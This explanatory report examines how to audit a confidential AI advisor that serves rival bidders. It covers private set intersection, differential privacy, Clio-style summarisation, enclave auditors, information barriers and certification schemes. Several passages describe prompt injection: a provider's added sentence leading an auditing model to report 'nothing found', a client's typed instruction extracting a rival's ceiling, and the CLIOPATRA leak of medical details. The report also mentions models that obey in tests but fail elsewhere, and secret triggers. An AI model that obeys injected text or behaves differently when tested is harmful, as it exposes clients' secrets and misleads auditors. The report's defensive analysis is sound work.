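*Private set intersection* lets two parties find which items are on both their lists without revealing the others. *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which Alice has the letters in "private" and Bob has the letters in "secret". Alice learns that they share r, t and e, but nothing about Bob's other letters.

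In an audit, Alder's list could contain the distinctive sentences and figures from its confidential papers, and Birch's list could contain everything the advisor has told Birch. A match would suggest a leak. If the auditor had planted a canary, Birch's software could search for it directly, but private set intersection can be used to search for Alder's real secrets without revealing them to Birch.

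Exchanging ordinary hashes would not be safe. If Alder sent Birch the hash of "£840 million", Birch could hash every whole-million figure from £500 million to £1,500 million and see which one matched. Each side therefore disguises its items with a secret number. In one common method, the software turns each item x into a number h(x). Alder raises its numbers to a secret power a, and Birch raises its own to a secret power b, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. They swap lists, and each applies its own power to the other's list. Because

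(h(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (h(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

the same sentence ends up as the same number on both lists. Birch can't test guesses on its own, because it doesn't know a.

The two clients learn how long each other's lists are and which items match. Even an innocent match can be revealing, since Alder learns that Birch is studying Cedar if both lists contain a line from Cedar's annual report. NIST describes a variant that reveals only the number of matches, which the clients could send only to the auditor.

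Each client also has to trust the other to submit an honest list. Birch could leave out the sentence that incriminates it, or list every figure from £500 million to £1,000 million to find out whether Alder's ceiling is among them. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum warn that such substitutions work even against versions of the protocol designed to resist cheating (*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, 2025). The provider could make them harder by requiring Birch to commit to each of the advisor's answers as it arrives, before anyone knows which ones an auditor will care about.

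Exact matching takes little enough computation for everyday use. Apps already use it to find which of a person's contacts have joined a service and to check passwords against lists of stolen ones. An auditor could use it to check whether a particular sentence from Alder's board paper had reached Birch word for word. It would miss the same information if the advisor had reworded it, for example by telling Birch that "the other side is close to its limit".

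Arpaci and colleagues' own method finds items that appear on at least t of N lists. They designed it for institutions that want to spot internet addresses attacking several of them at once. Each participant turns each item into a number, using a secret key that the participants share but the organisation that collects the results does not have. If t is 2, the participants are numbered, and each multiplies the item's number by its participant number before sending it. For example, if a sentence becomes 7, participant 3 sends 21 and participant 5 sends 35. The points (3, 21) and (5, 35) lie on a straight line through zero, so the collector can tell that both participants have the same item but not what it is. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to identify, and real versions use numbers so large that points almost never line up by chance.

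With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses from each, the calculation took 170 seconds. A provider with 3,000 clients would need far longer, because the collector has to try every group of t clients, and 3,000 clients form about 4.5 million pairs or 4.5 billion groups of three. The simplest version also fails if one participant gives the collector the key, because the collector could then test guesses about everyone's items. A safer version divides the key among several holders, at least one of whom must refuse to help the collector cheat, but it requires more communication.

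This method could reveal that Alder, Birch and a third client had all received the same sentence urging them to add 5 per cent. But a language model seldom words the same advice identically for three clients, so the method would usually miss the repetition.

### Looking for similar meanings

Software can compare meanings by turning each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar sentences get similar lists. *Fuzzy* private set intersection then finds items within a chosen distance of each other. *xDup* (2026) uses this approach to help humanitarian organisations find records of the same person even when the details differ slightly.

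In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two lists of 262,144 items, each made up of 64 numbers. This took about two to four minutes, depending on how far apart matching items could be, and the two sides exchanged between 6.8 and 13.1 gigabytes of data. But their method for items this long assumes that no two items on the same list have nearby values in any of the 64 positions, which they acknowledge is "not entirely realistic". A client's sentences would almost certainly violate this assumption, and embeddings of text often contain several hundred numbers rather than 64. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) says that inefficiency still hinders practical use of such methods.

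Faster methods would not help the auditor identify which matches matter. "Our limit is £840 million" and "our limit is £790 million" have nearly the same embedding, but only one of them repeats Alder's secret. Two bidders for the same company will also have hundreds of similar sentences for ordinary reasons. Accepting only very close matches would miss a good paraphrase, while accepting looser ones would make almost any two bidders look suspicious.

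### Counting recommendations

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. An auditor could use it to count how many clients the advisor told to raise their bids by 5 per cent. Each client's software answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, then splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. All the arithmetic here ignores hundreds, so 101 counts as 1. The software sends the two numbers to servers run by different organisations.

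| Client | Answer | Piece for server A | Piece for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Birch | 1 | 82 | 19 |
| Elm Bank | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 2 | 64 | 38 |

Each server publishes only its total, and 64 + 38 = 102, which counts as 2. Server A receives 37 from Alder, but 37 is equally likely whether Alder's answer was yes or no. The two organisations could recover every answer by combining their records, so the clients have to trust at least one of them not to. A client could also try to distort the count by submitting 50 instead of 1. To rule this out, each client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is either 0 or 1, but the proof doesn't show that the answer is true.

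Adding numbers this way takes little computation, but running a large language model on pieces of data would be extremely slow. Some earlier systems needed users' devices to stay online through several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system in which each phone sends a single message. Small committees of users' devices hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with some noise added, but not any individual's data. Google also runs the calculation in an enclave. It uses both protections because researchers regularly find new side channels in enclaves, and the encryption should keep individual data secret even if the enclave fails.

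Private counting is well suited to detecting steering, because rivals could average their valuations without showing them to one another. After each sale, the client's software would report how far the valuation was above or below the price, capped at 50 per cent either way. With 400 reports, an advisor that added 5 per cent to every valuation would be easy to spot. The auditor could not use the average to determine whether Birch had received Alder's ceiling, because one leak would hardly change it.

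### Why noise hides a pair

Even a total can reveal information about an individual client. If the published count of clients told to add 5 per cent is two, and Birch knows it is one of them, Birch learns that one other client received the same advice. Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise. Changing one client's figure can move the average of 400 valuations by at most 0.25 percentage points (100 ÷ 400). Noise of about 0.35 points is therefore enough to protect each client with ε = 1, and a bias of 5 per cent remains easy to see.

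The same protection makes a pattern involving two clients almost impossible to find. For a count, a standard kind of noise exceeds any positive number x with probability

½ × e^(−εx)

Suppose ε is 1 and the auditor investigates whenever the published count is at least 3.9. If the advisor gave nobody the suspicious advice, noise alone would trigger an investigation about 1 per cent of the time (½ × e^−3.9). If it gave the advice to Alder and Birch, the true count would be 2, and the noise would add the remaining 1.9 or more about 7 per cent of the time (½ × e^−1.9), so the auditor would usually miss the pair. If it gave the advice to ten clients, the auditor would miss them only about once in 900 attempts.

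A better calculation cannot avoid this. When ε is 1, two clients' data together can multiply the probability of any result by at most e², or about 7.4. A test that raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time can therefore detect a pair at most 7.4 per cent of the time. With this kind of noise, detecting the pair 90 per cent of the time at the same false-alarm rate would take an ε of about 2.8. But someone who was 50 per cent sure that Alder had received the advice could then become 94 per cent sure. Each further question would also reduce every client's protection.

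### Letting an AI read and summarise

Counting works only if the auditor already knows which recommendation to count. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that its staff had not thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
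2. Software turns these short answers into embeddings and groups similar ones. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Software arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can explore on a map.

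Staff see the descriptions and the size of each group but not the conversations. To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, it got 84 per cent right. People who checked 200 summaries of real conversations judged 96 per cent accurate, and found that about 3 per cent of conversations were in the wrong group.

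The team also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 per cent contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. This fell to about 1.5 per cent after the first step, and the final descriptions contained none. An AI model that had scored 98 per cent on a separate set of test cases made these judgements. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

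Clio could show an auditor that an advisor was urging many buyers to raise their bids, but not that Birch had received Alder's ceiling, because it would discard a group of two clients. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who misuse its models. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation. For these safety searches, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to particular accounts. An auditor looking for a link between two clients would be tempted to do the same.

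In 2026 Anthropic let outside research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use the system, now named Anthropic Insights. Each group chose questions for it to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, none of them from business customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

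Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. An auditor who asked "how did the advisor favour the seller?" would get an answer even if the advisor had not done so. Anthropic recommends always letting the model answer that there is nothing to report.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results. They failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. The appendix shows how someone can work out a withheld figure. If a group has 100 conversations, and the system reports that 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration.

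In a more hostile test, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted text that made their own copy of Clio reveal other users' medical details, and Clio's AI privacy checker flagged none of the 163 leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which weeks' conversations a study will use. That argument would be weaker for an audit that regularly covered every client, since a bidder might go to great trouble to learn a rival's limit.

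Some newer systems use mathematical limits instead of instructions to omit private details. *Urania* (2025) groups conversations and extracts keywords with differential privacy, and uses only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) tests a method of this type in which the model that writes the description receives only the keywords and a noisy count, so it can't repeat a sentence from Alder's conversation. But the noise that protects Alder would also hide a link between Alder and Birch.

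### An auditor sealed in an enclave

The provider could look for such a link by running an auditing model inside an enclave. The model would read both clients' conversations in full but could output only "nothing found" or "possible leak". Alder's and Birch's software would check the enclave's attestation before releasing the keys to their conversations. Unlike private set intersection, this method could recognise a paraphrase. The clients would have to trust the chip's maker, whoever reviewed the software, and the model's judgement.

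Google already runs a similar system for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how each phone encrypts its transcripts and specifies which programs may process them. Inside an enclave, a model sorts the transcripts into categories such as reminders and business meetings. Only noisy totals leave the enclave, with ε = 1 for each user in the paper's example. Google's developers can freely change the question they ask the model, because even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that user's answer. Slides published by USENIX give the example of a recording about an encounter with aliens, a category too rare for the system to release.

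A verdict on Alder and Birch could not include most of that noise, because the noise would hide the link. The clients' privacy would then depend on how little each verdict reveals and how rarely the auditor requests one.

Errors would be a serious problem if the model compared every pair of clients. A group of 3,000 clients forms about 4.5 million pairs. If the model flagged one innocent pair in 1,000, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms. If ten pairs had real leaks and it caught nine, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. Somebody would have to investigate the alarms, probably by reading the conversations that the enclave was supposed to protect.

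Checking every pair would also be expensive. If each comparison required the model to read 100,000 tokens, one full round would cost about $112,000 at the price of the small model that Clio used in 2024, and a more capable model would probably cost more. The enclave could reduce the cost and the false alarms by comparing only clients who had asked about the same company, but it would then miss a leak to a client who had never mentioned Cedar.

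Text in the conversations could mislead the auditing model. A dishonest provider could make the advisor add a sentence to its answers saying that an earlier review had cleared them. The auditing model might then report "nothing found", and nobody outside the enclave would see why. Birch could also type an instruction to report a possible leak only if the other client's ceiling was above £1,000 million. If the model followed it, the verdict would reveal whether Alder's ceiling was above that amount.

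One defence is to have the model read each conversation separately and fill in a fixed form, with spaces for the company, the figures mentioned and the advice given. Ordinary software would then compare the forms. Birch's instruction could corrupt Birch's form, but the model's context would not contain Alder's ceiling when it read the instruction.

Even a model that made no mistakes could reveal Alder's ceiling through repeated verdicts. Birch could type every figure from £500 million to £1,000 million into its own conversation and request an audit. If the model correctly reported that Alder's confidential figure appeared there, Birch would have halved the range of possible ceilings. Birch could find the ceiling with about ten such audits.

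The auditor could ignore figures Birch typed and consider only those the advisor introduced, but Birch might then try to get the advisor to list many possible prices. It would be safer to run audits on a fixed schedule, limit their number and keep the verdicts from the clients. But if the auditor finds a real leak, Alder will eventually have to know, and telling Alder which rival received Alder's ceiling would reveal that the rival was also a client.

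### Deciding what counts as suspicious

All these methods require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. Private set intersection needs a list of items, private counting needs a question with a definite answer, and the sealed auditor needs instructions. Clio can find unexpected patterns, but only if enough clients share them.

Suppose the advisor learns that Alder's loan offer expires on Friday and tells Birch to delay the auction until Monday. The advice includes no figures and repeats none of Alder's words. A person who read both conversations might notice how well the delay suited Birch, but a form with spaces for prices and companies would not record it. Asking the model filling in the form to report anything odd would cover more cases, but it would also produce more false alarms and give Birch more ways to manipulate the verdict.

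A tool that can compare every client's conversations can also be used to exploit those clients. An auditor could use it to check whether Alder's ceiling reached Birch, but someone at the provider might need only to change the question to learn which clients are planning to bid for Cedar. A bank's control room poses a similar danger.

Encrypting the conversations does not remove this danger if the provider can choose the questions. Each client's software could treat a new question like any other change to the enclave's program, and withhold its keys until someone the client trusted had reviewed the question. The review would delay even a question the auditor urgently wanted to ask after discovering a new kind of leak.

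## What should an audit of a confidential AI advisor contain?

Banks combine several controls to keep secrets apart. Barrack and colleagues list 15 elements of an information barrier that SEC staff expect to see, from watch lists to the disposal of documents. Most of these elements, like law firms' screens, have a counterpart in an AI service, but few match exactly.

| Part of a bank's or law firm's barrier | Nearest equivalent in an AI service | Where the match fails |
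|---|---|---|
| Private and public sides | Separate storage, memory and caches for each client | All clients still share the weights |
| Need to know | Software that lets a conversation open only its own client's files | A lawyer's agent may be entitled to open many clients' files |
| Wall crossing | An approved, logged transfer of a document | A banker stays restricted afterwards; a model can start afresh, but its saved notes remain |
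| Control room and watch list | A sealed program that compares conversations about one company | Whoever chooses its questions could find out what clients are planning |
| Restricted list | Refusing to advise on a company | The refusal reveals that the company has another suitor |
| Executives above the wall | Staff who can change the instructions or weights | They can alter the advice to every client at once |
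| Locked offices and key cards | Secure enclaves and staff permissions | The provider may own the machines it promises not to open |
| Email reviews | Automatic searches of the advisor's answers | The model may reword a secret |
| Trading surveillance and lookbacks | Searches of past activity and reruns of old conversations | A rival can use a leak without trading any shares |
| Staff training | Instructions to the model to keep secrets | The model may obey in tests and fail elsewhere |
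| Law firm's conflict check | Treating all clients as competitors | Clients never get to consent to a particular conflict |
| Disposal of documents | Deleting conversations, caches and backups | Deletion does not remove anything from the weights, and it destroys evidence |

An auditor can rerun a stored copy of the model with one document removed from its context, whereas a banker can't redo a meeting as if he had never heard a secret. The provider can also run separate copies of the model for rival clients, each with no record of the other client.

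The drawback is that all the copies behave alike. A dishonest banker can mislead only his own clients, but one new sentence in the standing instructions, or one new set of weights, can change the advice to thousands of clients overnight. The auditor should therefore pay particular attention to who can change the instructions or the weights.

### Before the service opens

The auditor can test the service with invented clients before it has any real ones. To check the provider's claim that it keeps each client's data separate, the auditor needs a map of every system that holds the data, including search indexes, logs and backups. Intapp, which sells barrier software to law firms, warns in *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* that a firm may block a matter in one system and leave it open in another. An agent can search all of these systems at once, so the auditor plants canaries in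 every system on the map and sends an agent to look for them.

Intapp also describes how an agent can start work on a new matter before the firm has finished setting up the barrier. It is safer to keep every new matter closed until someone deliberately opens it. In these tests the auditor sees code, settings and made-up secrets, but no client's text. The tests can miss a system left off the map, or a fault that appears only under untested conditions.

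If the advisor runs on another company's model, the map has to include that company's systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* tells auditors to check whether assessments covered connected third-party models. The auditor can test the claim that the model's maker can distinguish Alder from Birch by checking whether two invented clients share a cache. The auditor may never see the maker's logs or staff permissions, and would have to rely on the maker's contract instead.

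Suppose the provider also claims that only 12 reviewers can open clients' conversations. The auditor compares the system's permissions with the staff list, then tries to open an invented client's conversation from the accounts of an engineer, a researcher and, if the provider invests, a trader. The auditor should also try to open any charts of what clients ask about. The auditor learns employees' names and duties from these checks, but no client's secrets. The checks cannot rule out that one of the 12 reviewers will write down a figure and pass it on.

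To test whether the advisor is loyal to its clients, the auditor needs the advisor's standing instructions, a list of the provider's investments and fees, and the results of matched cases in which buyers and sellers ask for the same valuation. The provider can show the instructions only to the auditor, but clients should see the list of investments. The auditor could still miss a bias that raises every valuation equally, or one that only a secret trigger activates.

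### While clients are using it

An audit can be out of date within days. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe *configuration drift*, in which the model stays the same but a new tool, filter, memory setting or instruction changes how the service behaves. They say auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when an assumption stops being true. Suppose an auditor approves the advisor with memory turned off, and the provider turns it on nine days later. The finding about leaks should then lapse until someone has tested the new feature.

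The provider claims that nobody ever changes the advisor's instructions or weights without review. Its log should record who wrote each version, who else approved it and why, and how it performed on the matched cases. Attestation can confirm that clients are getting the version in the log, and the auditor can ask the advisor the same questions every day to catch unrecorded changes. An urgent security fix could take effect at once and be reviewed the next day. Clients would see the dates and reasons for changes, and the auditor would also see the text of the instructions. The log and these checks cannot show that an approved change is harmless, because the managers who approve it may be the ones who want to steer clients.

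To check how staff use their access, the provider should tell Alder each time a staff member opens one of its conversations, and why. The auditor would see these records for all clients, identified by code number, and compare a sample with the fault reports or abuse alerts that supposedly led staff to open the conversations. This check would not detect copies that staff made by an unlogged route.

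The audit also needs a log of the software's own activity. Intapp warns that an AI tool may comply with a barrier without recording that it did, so the firm can't prove it later. Pereyra wants firms to be able to trace every document an agent opens to one matter and to the barrier settings in force at the time. If the log identifies documents by random numbers, an auditor can confirm, without reading any files, that the software opened only Birch's files during Birch's conversations. The auditor would still need evidence that the log was complete.

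Most reviews of possible leaks will find nothing, and the provider should document these as carefully as the reviews that find something. Barrack and colleagues regard the missing records behind Wells Fargo's "no findings" reviews as the firm's most critical failure, because without them it had no evidence that its staff were following its policies. A reviewer should record what they searched, how they searched it, what they found and why they closed the case, in a log that nobody can edit later.

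The reviewer should also record any cut-off below which suspicious activity is ignored. Goldman Sachs eventually monitored trading around its analysts' huddles with software that ignored suspicious trades that made less than $650,000, according to Barrack and colleagues. A clean result from that system was no evidence against leaks that led to smaller profits.

To test whether reviewers would notice a leak, the auditor can stage leaks between invented clients and redo a random sample of closed reviews. If reviewers had wrongly closed one case in ten, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those mistakes about 96 per cent of the time. Redoing a real review means reading real conversations, so the auditor should do it only for clients who have agreed, and those clients may not be typical.

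Private counting can test for steering among real clients by comparing their valuations with later sale prices. It would reveal a bias that affected most clients, but not one that favoured only Birch.

### After a suspected leak

Suppose Birch wins Cedar with £842 million and Alder complains the next day. The provider must immediately stop deleting the relevant conversations, logs and versions of the model. If it paused deletion only for Alder and Birch, the staff who carried out the order would learn that the two were connected. It is safer to pause deletion for all clients for a fixed period and keep everything encrypted. If Alder and Birch had chosen zero data retention, the only copies of their conversations would be those they had kept themselves.

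The auditor can then test the claim that none of Alder's information entered Birch's contexts. Alder supplies distinctive sentences and figures from its papers, and a program in an enclave searches Birch's conversations for them. Nobody reads anything unless the program finds a match, in which case a single investigator reads the passage around it. The search could miss a reworded secret, or one that reached Birch through an employee.

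Rerunning a client's conversation can help an auditor distinguish steering from shared advice. Suppose the auditor runs Birch's conversation 100 times on the stored version of the model, and the model suggests an average bid of £840 million. If the average falls to £800 million when the auditor removes the standing instructions, the instructions were probably steering Birch. If it stays at £840 million and none of Alder's text is in the context, shared advice is more likely, though a bias in the weights would produce the same result. Because the reruns use Birch's real conversation, they should take place in an enclave that releases only the averages.

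To check for self-dealing, the auditor takes the list of staff who opened Alder's conversations and compares it with trades that the provider, its owners and its employees made in Cedar's shares. This exposes employees' finances rather than clients' secrets, and it would miss a trade made through a friend's account.

The provider should run such searches whenever a deal becomes public, even if nobody has complained. A search run after the announcement would not hint at a secret bid, although Alder's ceiling and the names of losing bidders are still confidential. A program could take every takeover in the week's news and look for unusual staff access or trading in the months before. Covering every announced deal would avoid revealing which companies clients had asked about. SEC staff have similarly urged banks to look for suspicious trading even in companies they did not represent, according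 to Barrack and colleagues.

Barrack and colleagues recommend that lawyers lead the investigation of a serious breach, so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. The firm then decides whether to notify clients and compensate them. This suits the provider better than it suits Alder, which might never learn the outcome. The provider's contract should therefore promise each affected client a written finding that there was a leak, that there was no sign of one, or that there was too little evidence to tell.

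AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has suggested that the record of an AI incident include the source of the failure, how long it took to detect, and which control limited the loss. Other clients could learn from such a record without seeing any of Alder's secrets.

### Who should audit, and who should pay?

If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can reduce auditing to rubber-stamping. They list other ways to fund audits, including payment by insurers or business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence of how well each works.

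One paper argues that insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Two of its contributors work for AIUC, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. The argument is weaker for confidential advice, because undetected leaks don't lead to claims.

Clients bear the loss from a leak even if no one detects it. Adding £300 a year to each of 3,000 subscriptions would raise £900,000 a year for audits. A committee of clients from different industries could choose the auditor for a fixed term, so the provider could not dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

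Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. An auditor that may see bidding plans should not trade shares or advise bidders. Clients could also divide the work between two firms so that neither builds up a large collection of secrets. One would test the software with invented clients, and the other would read real passages only after a match.

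### Should the provider have to prove separation?

English courts make a firm in KPMG's position prove that there is no real risk of a leak. The same rule makes sense for an AI provider, because the provider keeps the logs and decides which features to offer. But if two similar bids were enough to start an investigation, every losing bidder could demand one, and each investigation would risk exposing the winner's conversations.

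A fair compromise would be to make Alder show that it gave the advisor a relevant secret, and that coincidence or public information is a poor explanation for Birch's bid. The bank's private refusal to lend Alder more than £840 million would be good evidence of this. The provider would then have to show that the secret had not reached Birch. If the provider had not kept the necessary logs, it should lose the dispute, because providers could otherwise protect themselves by keeping poor records. This rule should not apply if Alder had asked for zero retention.

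Alder cannot gather even this much evidence of steering, because it sees only its own advice. So the provider should have to regularly publish results from matched cases, even if no one has complained.

### When should rivals get separate systems?

Two law firms that sometimes meet in court can reasonably share a service that passes these tests. Bidders in the same auction have more to lose from a small leak, and each might pay for its own copy of the model, with its own cache, storage and encryption keys. The equipment would cost little compared with an £840 million purchase. But two identical copies would still value Cedar at twelve times profit. A bidder that wants an independent opinion needs a different model and preferably a person who has not seen either model's answer.

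The provider should refuse the work if separation would not remove the conflict, for example because the provider owns part of Cedar. It should also refuse to let one agent negotiate for both the buyer and the seller. A refusal could reveal that Birch has a rival, so the provider should publish its rules in advance and apply them regardless of who its other clients are. One rule might be that it never advises on the purchase of a company in which it holds shares.

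### What existing certificates and laws cover

Many companies already ask for a *SOC 2 report*, in which an accountant examines a service's controls over customers' data. The accountant uses criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The title of the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) lists the five subjects a report can cover. Only specified readers who understand the service may see the report, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

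Alder should ask whether its provider's report covers confidentiality or only security, and whether it includes the advisor's memory and agents. A thorough report could give good evidence about staff permissions, but is not designed to show whether the advice favours someone else. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises checking that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits.

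An *ISO/IEC 42001* certificate covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The US accreditation body ANAB first accredited a firm to issue these certificates in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* lists Anthropic and Microsoft (for Copilot) among the companies seeking certification. A certified company can still overlook a fault that lets Birch open Alder's chats.

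A newer standard, AIUC-1, addresses this risk more directly. According to myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, it requires a company that combines data from several sources to have safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another, with a check every 12 months. The company should also get customers' consent, for example by telling them when it will combine their data with a competitor's.

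KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had received the AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and for malicious instructions hidden in data. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the two organizations announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems. Consent forms and tests for malicious instructions would not reveal that an advisor had pushed two bidders in the same direction.

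AI companies let outsiders inspect little more than this. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and rarely, if ever, saw training data. An auditor could not rerun Birch's conversation under either Anthropic's research programme, which excluded business customers' conversations, or the outside review of Google's private AI system.

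Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The lowest typically involves examining one system for a few weeks, and it was the best anyone had achieved. The highest would involve continuous checks designed to detect a company actively deceiving its auditors, which is not yet feasible. An audit today is therefore much more likely to uncover a provider's mistakes than a determined fraud.

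Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that a company that complies with the code is presumed to meet the EU AI Act. According to their comparison, the code covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and some social harms. A leak from Alder to Birch might count as a security failure, but deliberate steering by the provider does not fit easily into any of these categories.

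In American financial law, Section 15(g) requires barriers at broker-dealers, and Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places similar duties on registered investment advisers. If Alder's bank gives Alder's plans to an AI tool, the bank's own policies should cover the tool. A software company that is neither a broker-dealer nor a registered adviser has no duty under these provisions to run a control room, although its employees are still subject to insider trading law.

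### The case against heavy auditing

An audit that costs £900,000 a year comes to £300 per client for a provider with 3,000 clients, but £18,000 per client for a provider with 50. Requiring such an audit would favour the largest providers and could drive small specialists out of business. More clients would then rely on the same few models and make more similar mistakes.

Auditing also creates new opportunities for leaks, because logs can be stolen and an auditor can rerun last year's conversations only if someone has kept them. For a client who mainly fears theft, a service that promptly deletes everything may be safer than one that lets an auditor check whether it keeps clients' information separate.

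The auditors may also do their work badly. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of fabricating evidence for security certificates. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower also said that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Sacra puts the alleged number of nearly identical reports at 493. Delve's chief executive denied the allegations, calling them "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance.

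Accountants were already worried about copied reports. An auditor quoted in the Journal of Accountancy in February said that any five reports from some firms were identical except for the client's logo. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new advice for accountants who check other firms' work. If they see warning signs, they should compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

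A worthless certificate can be worse than none if Alder trusts it and shares a ceiling it would otherwise have kept private. IANS adds that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

These objections apply most strongly to routinely reading real conversations, which an auditor could do only for clients who consent or who can give a specific reason for suspicion. They apply much less to tests with invented clients, comparisons of staff permissions, and logs of changes to the model. Those checks are cheaper and don't require anyone to read a client's secrets.
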